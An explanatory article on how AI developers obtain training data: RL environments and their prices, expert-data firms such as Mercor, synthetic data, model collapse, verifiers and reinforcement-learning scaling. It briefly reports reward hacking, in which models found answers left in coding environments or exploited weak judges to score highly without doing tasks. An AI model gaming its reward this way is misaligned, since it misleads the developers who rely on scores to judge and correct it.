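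More and more of this work goes into reinforcement learning (RL) environments. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and the training program makes the behaviour in its better attempts more likely. An RL environment is a simulated workplace or task with a scoring rule, where the model can make these attempts without harming a real business. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for Epoch AI's newsletter. Their examples include a copy of Airbnb in which the model looks for the cheapest two-bedroom flat on certain dates, and a copy of Excel in which it builds a table of revenue by region. A copied application can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often supports only one because setting up another version of the code is cheap.

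### One task from request to training

Suppose a developer wants its model to be better at office administration. In an example from 硅星人Pro, a boss leaves the assistant a one-line request to arrange a trip to Shanghai next week to meet someone. An expert who has done this kind of job writes the request and decides what a good result would look like.

Engineers then build the imaginary company's mailbox, calendar and booking system, and fill them with messages that let the model work out who the boss means and when both people are free. If the model sends an email, the system has to respond as a real one would, even if the model does something nobody planned for. Many suppliers avoid this difficulty by delivering a fixed recording of one person doing the task. The engineers must also be able to reset everything between attempts and keep simultaneous attempts from interfering with each other.

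The task also needs a verifier, which is a program, test or model that checks whether the result is correct. Confirming that an email was sent isn't enough, because the model may have sent it to the wrong person or left out the attachment. The expert therefore lists the conditions a good result must meet, often 40 or 50 and sometimes more than 100.

Before using the task, the developer has to know how often the current model succeeds at it. Common training methods compare different attempts at the same task, so they don't improve the model if every attempt gets the same score. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% to 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At 2%, 64 attempts have a 73% chance of including a success (1 − 0.98^64), and 128 have a 92% chance. If the model never succeeds, a second expert can try the task without seeing the solution,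 to check that it is possible. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, the developer may replace the task with a harder one.

The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In some coding tasks, models have found the answer in later versions of the code that the builders had left in the environment. Builders usually need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes.

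When the task is ready, the model attempts it repeatedly, the verifier scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters. Developers can also save the successful attempts as worked examples. According to one founder, developers trailing the leaders tend to prefer this second method because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run.

### What a task costs

Barber and Denain collected these prices:

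| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task with its scoring rule | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A supplier's contract with one developer | often six or seven figures a quarter |

A $300,000 copy that supports 300 tasks adds $1,000 to the cost of each. Exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as a shared licence, since the supplier can't sell the same work again. 硅星人Pro reports that in China, a record of a user's actions costs 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (very roughly $150 to $450), and a complete record of a work task costs about 10,000 yuan.

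Training on a task can cost more than buying it. Mechanize, which sells RL environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task. A $200 task that teaches the model nothing would therefore waste about $2,400 of computing, twelve times its price. Mechanize benefits from persuading customers to buy expensive tasks, but the reasoning holds for any developer whose computing costs are that high.

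### Mercor and the size of the trade

Mercor, which recruits experts for AI developers, is the best-documented company in the trade. It started in 2023 as a hiring service. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* puts its gross revenue in the first half of 2026 at $614 million, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make foundation models.

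Gross revenue is everything customers pay. About two-thirds of it goes to the experts, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarises the same report. Mercor's gross margin rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

Dagens PS reports that Mercor's own website lists average pay of $111 an hour, with advertised ranges of $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering $400 an hour for a civil rights attorney. But the industry average for AI trainers is only $31, according to salary data that Mercor compiled, and some people who label data in Swedish report earning as little as €3.

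At $111 an hour, two-thirds of $614 million pays for about 3.7 million hours, or roughly 3,500 people working full time for six months. Brazeal and Shimozawa reported in *When you go from $2 million a month* (May 2026) that more than 30,000 contractors were active each week, which works out to an average of less than five hours a week each. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes full-time employees with a second job, professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees.

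Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026). Investors had valued it at about $10 billion a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). Mercor claims $3 billion in annualised gross revenue, according to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*. That figure is the latest month's sales of $250 million multiplied by twelve, and Mercor has not yet earned that much in any year.

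Some of Mercor's other claims deserve more caution. Foody writes that more than five million experts in its network are being paid to train models, which is hard to reconcile with 30,000 active contractors a week unless the figure counts nearly everyone who has ever signed up. The company also says that demand from AI developers is three to four times what it can supply, and estimates that developers have obtained only 2% to 5% of the data they need. It gives no calculation for either claim, and it has an interest in making both because it is raising money. Sacra's *Mercor* mentions an earlier average pay of just over $85 an hour. The increase since then could reflect a shortage of experts, but it could also mean that the company now hires more specialists.

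There is no reliable total for the industry. Inc. Russia relays TechCrunch's figures for two competitors, Handshake and Micro1. 硅星人Pro cites Forbes for Surge AI. Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* cites Bloomberg for Scale AI.

| Company | Gross revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion | Annualised, autumn 2026 |
| Surge AI | about $1.2 billion | 2024 |
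| Handshake | over $1 billion | Annualised, 2026 |
| Scale AI | about $870 million | 2024 |
| Micro1 | $500 million | Annualised, summer 2026 |

These add up to about $6.6 billion a year, although the sum mixes different years and not all the customers are AI developers. Estimates of buyers' spending suggest a similar scale. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025) cites a Time magazine estimate that each leading developer spends about $1 billion a year on human data. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than that on RL environments alone.

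### Data spending and computing spending

Computing costs AI companies far more than expert data does. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. That is more than ten times what all foundation-model makers together paid Mercor in the same six months. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. Over a full year, the two companies would spend roughly $31 billion on such computing, nearly five times the combined sales of the five data companies, which also supply Google, Meta and many others.

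Zhu and Kang reached the opposite conclusion for 2024. They compared the total estimated revenue of data-labelling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, with the cost of computing for six well-known models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

The result depends on what counts as computing. Zhu and Kang included only the final training run, which produces the released model, and left out earlier research and the construction of data centres. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) report that final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, and for 22.6% and 12.3% at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai in roughly the following year. The companies spent the rest on experiments, generating synthetic data and models they never released.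 If final runs were a tenth of the total for all six models, Zhu and Kang's ratio of 3.1 would fall to about 0.3. Even that would probably be too high for these models, because it counts everything the labelling companies sold, including work for other customers.

Zhu and Kang also examined two models with published training details. MiniMax-M1's reinforcement learning used about 140,000 examples and cost about $500,000 in computing. Having people label those examples at an assumed $100 each would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much. For SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries, they estimated $60,000 for 600 annotations and $360 for computing, a ratio of 167. But computing cost only about $3.60 per example for MiniMax-M1 and 60 cents for SkyRL-SQL, compared with Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task for leading developers. At $2,400, computing costs more than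 nearly any task on Barber and Denain's price list. Zhu and Kang's comparison is therefore most useful for small developers with efficient training methods, for whom expert data may well be the largest expense.

Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024. They attribute most of that figure to Mercor, which grew from almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of growth across the industry. If the whole industry had grown 88-fold to reach its 2024 revenue of at least $2 billion, it would have earned only about $24 million in 2023.

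### Patel's case that expert data drives progress

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel argued that better and broader data has been the main source of recent AI progress. He reasoned that a model can't learn a task through reinforcement learning if it never succeeds at it, so it first needs examples that give it some chance of success. He thinks each skill requires enormous numbers of examples from at least hundreds of experts. He has since changed his mind about how soon AI will match the best human experts.

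He points to advertisements on data companies' websites for people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings and consultants to prepare market research, among dozens of other narrow jobs. These are good evidence that developers buy very specific data, but weaker evidence that a model needs all of it, since a developer with billions to spend may buy data that brings only a small improvement.

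Patel's other evidence is that open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A competitor can train on a leading model's answers, he argues, but can't copy its training tricks that way, so data must account for most of the lead. Anthropic says MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, which supports the claim that competitors copy data. But a leading model's answers also reflect the algorithms and computing that went into making it, so a competitor that trains on them gets some of the benefit of those too. Denain and Wu add that ideas spread through publications and rumours, and that knowing something is possible helps competitors decide what to try. A short lag therefore can't show how much of the original progress came from data.

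In *Ryan Greenblatt*, a Dwarkesh Podcast debate published in August 2026, Patel also cited a recent Business Insider report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize. He argued that companies that understand AI well apparently think this kind of data is worth a great deal.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks that spending on human experts explains much less of the progress. His judgement, which is not based on a study, is that AI progress would be less than 25% slower if each company could spend only about $100 million a year on people who make or label individual pieces of data. That limit would still allow a good deal of expert data, since $100 million buys between 50,000 and 500,000 tasks at Barber and Denain's prices. Models could therefore need some expert data for many skills, as Patel says,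 even if most of the recent increase in spending made little difference, as Greenblatt thinks.

Greenblatt's main argument is that companies spend much more on computing and researchers than on data. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that the ratio of computing to data spending is something like 10 or 20 to 1. Patel accepted that computing dominates spending, but replied that oil is only about 1.5% of the economy and the economy would still stop without it. Patel also thinks developers spend more on computing partly because they can expand it more easily than data.

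A simple formula from economics helps to show where Greenblatt and Patel disagree. Suppose the speed of progress is proportional to C^(1−s) × D^s, where C is spending on computing, D is spending on data, and s is a number between 0 and 1. A company that wants the fastest progress for its money will spend a share s of its combined computing and data budget on data. If it spends 10 times as much on computing as on data, s is 1/11, and cutting data spending from $1 billion to $100 million slows progress by 19% (1 − 0.1^(1/11)). If it spends 20 times as much, the same cut slows progress by 10%. Both results fit Greenblatt's estimate. However, the formula assumes that extra computing can always make up for missing data to some degree. Patel's oil comparison implies that it can't when the cuts are large, and a spending ratio isn't enough to determine who is right.

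Greenblatt also doubts that data spending has grown particularly fast, but Mercor is a counterexample. Its annualised revenue rose about fourfold in ten months, from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $3 billion in October 2026, according to Sacra. Anthropic's research computing had a similar increase, growing roughly fivefold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Mercor may have grown partly by taking business from competitors, in which case total spending on data rose more slowly than its revenue.

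Another of his reasons is that environments have improved since 2024 mainly because researchers know better which ones to build and AI does much of the building. He counts better filtering of web pages as research too, since a researcher can test a filter on a few chips without paying anyone to write new text. Some evidence from suppliers supports his point about AI labour. Foody says Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employees' salaries, although salaries don't include contractors' pay. But a researcher told Barber and Denain that most AI-written copies of websites are too buggy to be useful, and their interviewees also treated contractors' use of chatbots as a problem to guard against.

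Greenblatt thinks most labelling depends on generally good judgement rather than on knowing more than the model does. The interviews are some evidence against this, because one founder considered knowledge of the field and skill at prompting more important for writing tasks than knowledge of machine learning. But prompting is a fairly general skill, and another interviewee thought heavy users of AI models could be better than AI researchers at finding what the models can't yet do.

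His last reason is that skills transfer between fields. He says Anthropic does not seem to be hiring many mathematicians and security experts to label data, yet its models keep improving in both fields. Outsiders can't easily verify the claim about hiring, because developers often hire through suppliers. For example, Surge AI supplies Anthropic, and the mathematician Bogdan Grechuk of the University of Leicester writes problems for Surge. Greenblatt also notes that models have become much better at writing essays, which are hard to score automatically. But a founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks transfer to other abilities less well than some other tasks do, and METR's poor results with AI-designed evaluations also suggest that transfer is limited.

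Greenblatt expects transfer to work mostly through learning on the job. A model that has practised in many different environments could learn how to adapt to unfamiliar ones, so a developer would not need data on chip factories before sending it to work in one. He compares this with reading code, where a current model can understand a large program in an hour about as well as a person might in a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years. Patel doubts that this extends to jobs that depend on experience. He thinks a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran would not know what to do, while Greenblatt thinks a quick learner with some time to prepare would do fairly well.

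Greenblatt and Patel have suggested ways to test their views. Greenblatt would have a leading model build two post-training programmes, one with the latest methods and very few human experts and the other with 2024 methods and a great many experts, then compare the results. Patel is working with a student, Jerry Han, on an experiment that combines the best training methods from each year since 2019 with 2026 data, and 2026 methods with the data from each year. Patel's experiment would separate the effect of methods from the effect of data, but it would not separate the effect of paid expert work from that of better web filtering, the distinction Greenblatt cares about.

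### How much each skill needs

Existing examples suggest that the amount of expert data needed for a skill varies widely. SkyRL-SQL matched GPT-4o and o4-mini at writing database queries with about 600 examples. A model trained on nearly 2,000 of Mercor's cases ranks first on Mercor's own corporate law test, Sacra reports, but gets only 26.6% of the tasks right on the first try. A training team told 硅星人Pro that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can make a model quite strong in a specialised field.

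Those numbers give a rough cost for Patel's version, in which every field needs its own data. Foody counts more than 800 occupations in the United States. Covering them all would cost $1.6 billion at 10,000 tasks each and $200 a task, or $160 billion at 100,000 tasks each and $2,000 a task. Leading developers could easily pay the lower figure, but the higher one is about eight times what OpenAI is projected to spend on research computing in 2026. Both figures would be lower if training on one occupation's tasks also improved performance in others.

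### What money cannot quickly buy

Even with a larger budget, a company can hire only from a limited number of specialists. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments that train models to resist hidden malicious instructions. He needs expert red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, and told Transformer that there are only so many top ones to hire. The shortage gets worse as models improve, because fewer people can write problems the models can't solve. According to Dagens PS, Grechuk writes problems that he is convinced no model will solve for two years, gives them to the latest ChatGPT and sees the answer half an hour later.

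In less specialised fields, supervising experts is harder than finding them. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Another said that this supervision was all that limited the company's revenue. McIntyre warns that builders who go too fast will "just produce slop". Flaws can remain even in widely used tests. OpenAI examined 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. Chinese developers have begun to test whether the data they buy improves their models, and have stopped buying from some suppliers whose data was poor. Suppliers also have to watch for fraud. Sacra cites reports of manipulated bonus payments and suspected North Korean contractors at Mercor.

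Ramani and Wang pointed out that much of what specialists know is also tacit. Some suppliers buy the emails, chats and business records of bankrupt companies and use them to rebuild a workplace. One supplier wants only companies that had about 100 employees at their peak. These records show what an employee did but rarely why, so the supplier still has to find someone who can reconstruct the reasons. Filming experts at work has the same weakness, and McIntyre considers such recordings too unstructured for current training methods.

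## Training data made and checked by machines

Experts are scarce and hard to supervise, so developers also have machines produce training data, such as image captions written by models and data from physical simulators. For text, developers mainly rewrite documents they already have, copy a stronger model's answers (distillation), or generate many attempts at a task and keep the ones that a verifier accepts. Each method gets its new information from a different source, which determines whether it can fill a gap in coverage or only get more use out of existing data.

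### Rewriting documents

A developer can prompt a model to restate each web page in another form, such as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers, then mix the results with the original pages. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) gives an example in which a sentence about the origins of the Delphi method, a forecasting technique, becomes a question with a short answer. Ideally, the rewriting adds no new facts. Because the training data then contains each fact in several wordings, the model being trained gains less from memorising any one of them.

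The rewriter may also add knowledge from its own training. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested how much the benefit depends on this. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of educational web text, and used a rewriter of the same size trained on the same text. The only outside data used to train the rewriter was 1,000 sample rewrites by a stronger model, which taught it to follow instructions. At every model size, a mixture of original and rewritten text still gave a lower loss than the best run on the original text alone, so rewriting helps even when it adds almost no outside knowledge.

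Rewriting takes computing that could have gone into training. For a model with N parameters trained on D tokens, of which a share R comes from a rewriter with M parameters, Roberts and colleagues count this many operations:

6 × N × D + 4 × M × R × D

The total compute includes both training the model and rewriting the text, which involves reading the original pages and writing new ones. With a 1.7-billion-parameter rewriter and 32% rewritten text, rewriting takes more than half the total for a model with 300 million parameters, but less than 2% for one with 22 billion. Partly for this reason, the best share of rewritten text rose from under 10% at the smallest compute budget to 32% at the largest.

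For maths and code, the best share reached 100%, probably because the rewriter had trained on better maths and code than the web text contained. Models trained on its output clearly learned some of what it knew, but they could also outperform it. The 22-billion-parameter model predicted text better than the rewriter on 10 of 16 test sources, with about a tenth as much computing used for training.

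### What rewritten text is worth

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters. Rephrased text alone was no better than web text, but mixing the two worked much better than using either alone. The best share of rephrased text settled at around 30%, close to the 32% that Roberts and colleagues found for general text. Making the model that did the rephrasing larger helped only up to about 8 billion parameters.

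Estimates of the benefit vary widely. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports results for models with 8 billion parameters, which is larger than the models in most of these experiments. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) returned to their earlier problem of how to get the most from 200 million tokens with unlimited computing in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*.

| Study | Compared with | Benefit of rewritten text |
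|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | Unfiltered web text | Same loss 5 to 10 times sooner |
| *BeyondWeb* | RedPajama, a public web dataset | Training 7.7 times faster |
| *BeyondWeb* | An earlier rewritten dataset | Training 2.7 times faster |
| Yu and Xiong | Plain repetition of scarce text | Worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens |
| Kim and colleagues | Repetition with tuned regularisation | Worth 1.48 times as much text |

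The largest figures come from comparisons with messy web text, where much of the gain may be due to cleaning it up. Format probably also raised Yu and Xiong's figure, because they tested on exam-like questions and rewarded their rewriter partly for text related to a set of instruction-style tasks. Kim and colleagues' estimate is the most relevant to a developer who already repeats data and regularises well. Their gain levelled off at about 32 rewrites per document. It rose to 1.80 when they inserted machine-written explanations between the pieces of each document, making one very long document. If demand for data doubles every year, these two gains would postpone a shortage by about seven and ten months respectively.

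Commercial developers use the method on a large scale. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a report on an NVIDIA model, describes five rewriting prompts that produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. In *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues report that Arcee AI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for its largest model.

### Copying a stronger model

In distillation, a developer collects questions, generates answers with a stronger model (the teacher), and trains another model (the student) to reproduce those answers. The new information is whatever the teacher's answers contain that the student could not already produce. Distillation is very useful to a developer whose model is behind, but the developer with the best model has no stronger teacher to use.

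*It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs, takes distillation unusually far by training only on synthetic text, most of it derived from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Helper models turned about 80 million tokens of source text into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. A fifth of the questions called for a correction, a refusal or a hedged reply, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to answer everything confidently.

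The resulting 600-million-parameter model came within 5 points of Alibaba's similar-sized Qwen3 model on multiple-choice tests and within 1 point on open-ended ones, with at least 80 times fewer training tokens. It did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge, which the source articles did not cover. The saving in data also depended partly on a leading model's enormous dataset, because the helpers had learned from that model's answers.

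### Model collapse

If models keep learning from other models' output, errors can build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). Rare content disappears first. Suppose one document in a million mentions a certain disease, and a model that has learned this frequency exactly writes a million documents. The chance that none mentions the disease is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%. If none does, a model trained only on those documents can't learn about the disease. Over many generations, the output becomes less varied.

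To test this in language models, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia articles. They had it continue every 64-token passage with 64 tokens of its own, trained the next model on those continuations, and repeated the process. The first model had a perplexity of 34 on real text. Later models, which saw no original text, scored 20 to 28 points higher, which is worse. When each model's training data included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

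But developers have no reason to throw away their old data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained series of small models on simple children's stories. Error on held-out stories rose with every generation when they replaced the previous dataset with each model's output, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data.

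They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. If new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulates, the tenth generation's output is a tenth of the dataset and adds a hundredth as much error as the first. The total error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., so it stays below 1.65 times the first generation's error.

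Bounded error can still be higher than the error from real data alone. In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue that adding real data to synthetic data does not generally remove the harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. In one experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, an image model trained on accumulated data slowly got worse, and the faces it generated lost details such as glasses.

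Kang and colleagues' results suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters most. Rephrased web pages caused no visible harm in a single round of training. Textbook-style chapters, which a model had written from little more than keywords, led to notably higher loss when used alone. A rewritten page still contains a real document's rare details, but a model working from keywords has to supply the details itself. Collapse is therefore a serious risk when synthetic text is recycled carelessly, but it is a weak reason to avoid rewriting real documents.

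### Keeping the answers that pass

With a verifier, a model can produce training data better than its own average work. It attempts a task many times, the verifier checks each attempt, and the developer trains on the ones that pass. The new information is the verifier's verdict, and its quality depends on how often the verifier makes mistakes. If the model is right a share p of the time, and the verifier accepts a share t of right answers and f of wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are right is:

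p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

If a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and the model is right half the time, 95% of the accepted answers are right. When the model is right only 1% of the time, that share falls to 16%. A verifier that never accepts a wrong answer avoids this problem, however hard the task is.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards uses the rejected attempts too. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. Successes score 1 and failures 0, so the average is 0.25. The training program weights each attempt by the difference between its score and the average. It makes the tokens in the two successes more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and those in the six failures less likely, with a weight of 0.25.

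The best-known demonstration is *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek took a pretrained model and rewarded it for correct final answers and for following a set format, without first training it on worked solutions. The model's score on AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

### Why a model must succeed first

As with expert-built tasks, the model learns nothing from a problem if all eight attempts fail. Long tasks make this likely. A model that must get 20 decisions right and has a 50% chance on each succeeds about once in a million attempts. Pretraining doesn't have this problem because the text supplies the right next token.

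To raise a model's success rate above zero, developers use easier versions of the task, partial credit, or worked examples from people or a stronger model. According to *It's All Training*, many leading developers add written-out reasoning to pretraining data for this purpose. Verifiers therefore reduce the need for human demonstrations but don't remove it, because a model that never succeeds can't learn from them.

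Researchers disagree about how far practice can take a model. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more problems when given enough attempts. On this evidence, the training mostly made rare successes reliable. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) says more recent training lets models do tasks they could not have done before, however much computing they used when answering.

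### How reinforcement learning scales

Reinforcement learning also provides little information per attempt. A model may write 10,000 tokens and be marked only right or wrong. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford argues that reinforcement learning has delivered large gains mainly because it started from almost nothing.

Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published for its o1 model. Using 100 times as much computing to answer each question raised the model's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. OpenAI's training curve for o3 fits this estimate, since the score rose from 26% to 88% as training increased 10,000-fold.

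Scaling up reinforcement learning was affordable while it was a tiny part of the training budget. Once it costs as much as pretraining, as xAI's charts suggested it already did for Grok 4, increasing it tenfold makes the whole budget 5.5 times larger. Ord estimates that matching the jump from one GPT generation to the next would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning, and in late 2025 he expected perhaps one or two more cheap improvements. After that, progress would depend on giving models more computing time per answer, which raises the cost of every use.

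Epoch AI replies that these slopes come from a few points on one company's charts, and that better training methods can make the curve steeper. It cites experiments in which one method had more than twice the slope of another, though they were much smaller than OpenAI's training runs. Doubling the slope would cut Ord's 10,000-fold increase to 100-fold. Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, partly through distillation. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to be brittle and do better on benchmarks than elsewhere.

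The most detailed public curves are in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which fits scores to an S-shaped formula:

score = S + (A − S)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the computing used, S is the starting score, A is the ceiling, M is the computing that gives half the possible gain, and B is the steepness. Results from small runs predicted those of much larger ones. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, while others only made the model reach it sooner. The experiments used one mathematics dataset and mostly one 8-billion-parameter model, so the ceilings are weak evidence of what happens when a developer adds new kinds of task.

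Much of developers' work is adding and improving tasks. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, Greenblatt (2025) argued that better environments had already driven much of the previous year's progress, so further improvements would sustain the trend rather than break it. Since then, the length of tasks that agents can complete has grown faster than before. This is evidence against the slowdown Ord expected, although we can't tell from it how much of the growth came from reinforcement learning.

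### Mathematics as the strongest case

Mathematics is very well suited to machine-checked training. Transformer describes how a model can generate many problems, with the developer then keeping only those that pass a check. A program can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. About 10,000 OpenAI agents found a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026). The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months.

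People can't have supplied these answers as labels, because nobody knew them. Checking provided a training signal and let the agents discard failed attempts while they worked. Discarding failed attempts may have mattered a great deal for Navier–Stokes, since 10,000 agents working for 88 hours amounts to a century of continuous work by one agent. Djbinder's figures suggest that the models were not just searching for the results that are easiest to check, such as counterexamples. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

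The models needed human work as well as checkable answers. They were pretrained on an enormous amount of human mathematics, and experts are still paid to write hard problems for them. Human ideas may also have contributed more directly. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. No published experiment separates the effects of these factors. Most plausibly, human text gave the models their starting ability, and training on checkable answers produced much of the remaining improvement.

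### Tasks without a cheap check

Many valuable tasks have no equivalent of a proof checker. Transformer's examples include running a company successfully for decades and learning which medicines slow ageing, which might take 60 years. Testing a new chip-making process is quicker but expensive. Experts may disagree about whether an essay or a legal strategy is good.

For tasks whose answers are open to dispute, developers can have a model judge each attempt, often with an expert's rubric. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, compared an automated grader with human experts. The grader agreed with the experts about 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other, which was itself only about 71% of the time.

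High agreement can also be misleading. Yu and Xiong used a model to judge whether a rewrite was faithful to its source. It scored 95%, but it was trained on another model's labels, so the score doesn't show how often an expert would agree with it.

A judge that is good enough for ranking models may be too weak for training them. Suppose it accepts 70% of good work and 30% of bad work. If a model does good work half the time, 70% of the work the judge accepts is good. If the model does good work only 10% of the time, that share falls to 21%. The judge is therefore least useful on the tasks where the model has most to learn. Reward hacking can make this worse, because the model will produce more of whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

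A rubric can't replace an outcome that nobody has observed yet. A judge using a rubric can check that a drug trial is sensibly designed, but not whether the drug works.

### Transfer from checkable tasks

Developers would need fewer judges if skills learned on checkable tasks carried over to other work. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open models that had been trained to reason. Most of those that did well in mathematics showed little improvement elsewhere. The researchers then trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone in two ways. The gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other subjects, while imitating worked solutions often made the model worse at them. Transfer therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as the tasks.

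Those tests mostly used questions with known answers, and answering them is still far from running a project or advising a client. Greenblatt doubted that better checking of written proofs would help much even with software, where he guessed it would add less than three months' worth of progress. But he thought it could help with parts of programming that tests don't measure, such as writing code that other people can easily understand.

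## Forecasts that depend on data supply

Forecasters who expect very fast AI progress usually expect it to begin with AI research. Once AI systems can do the work of the researchers who build them, each generation could build a better one sooner. Forecasters call this recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if it speeds up sharply. These forecasts depend less on the supply of public text, which Villalobos and colleagues expect to run out between 2026 and 2032, than on whether anyone can collect records of long projects, research decisions and ordinary jobs.

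### Long projects and AI 2027

The best-known forecast of this kind is AI 2027, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025. The forecasters expected a "superhuman coder" by March 2027, meaning a system that programs as well as the experts at an AI company but much faster and more cheaply. They thought it would speed up AI research fivefold and lead to superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best people in every field, by the end of that year. They got the March 2027 date by extending the trend in METR's time horizons. They estimated that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about ten years on tasks like METR's, equivalent to about six months on messier real work.

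A critic on the forum LessWrong objected in 2025 that the data to train such a system hardly exists. A programmer on a six-month project draws on old code, test results, error reports and colleagues' comments, which the critic estimated at a million tokens or more. Models at the time handled long inputs badly. GPT-4.1 could accept a million tokens, but its accuracy on simple recall fell to 60% at 128,000 tokens. The critic argued that to do better, models would have to train on workflows, which record the drafts, mistakes and feedback behind a piece of work as well as the result. Almost no workflows are public, and models can't write good ones because they can't yet carry out long projects. The critic expected a delay of a few years to several decades.

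Part of this argument was too strong. The critic claimed that long inputs unavoidably dilute a model's attention, because the weights it gives to earlier tokens must add up to 1. But the weights don't have to be equal. If one token's score is s higher than that of N others, its weight is:

e^s/(e^s + N)

The token needs a lead of ln N to get half of the total weight. That is 11.8 for 128,000 tokens and 13.8 for a million, so an input about eight times longer requires only a slightly larger lead. The model still has to learn which token should get the lead, and the critic's point about training data still applies to that learning.

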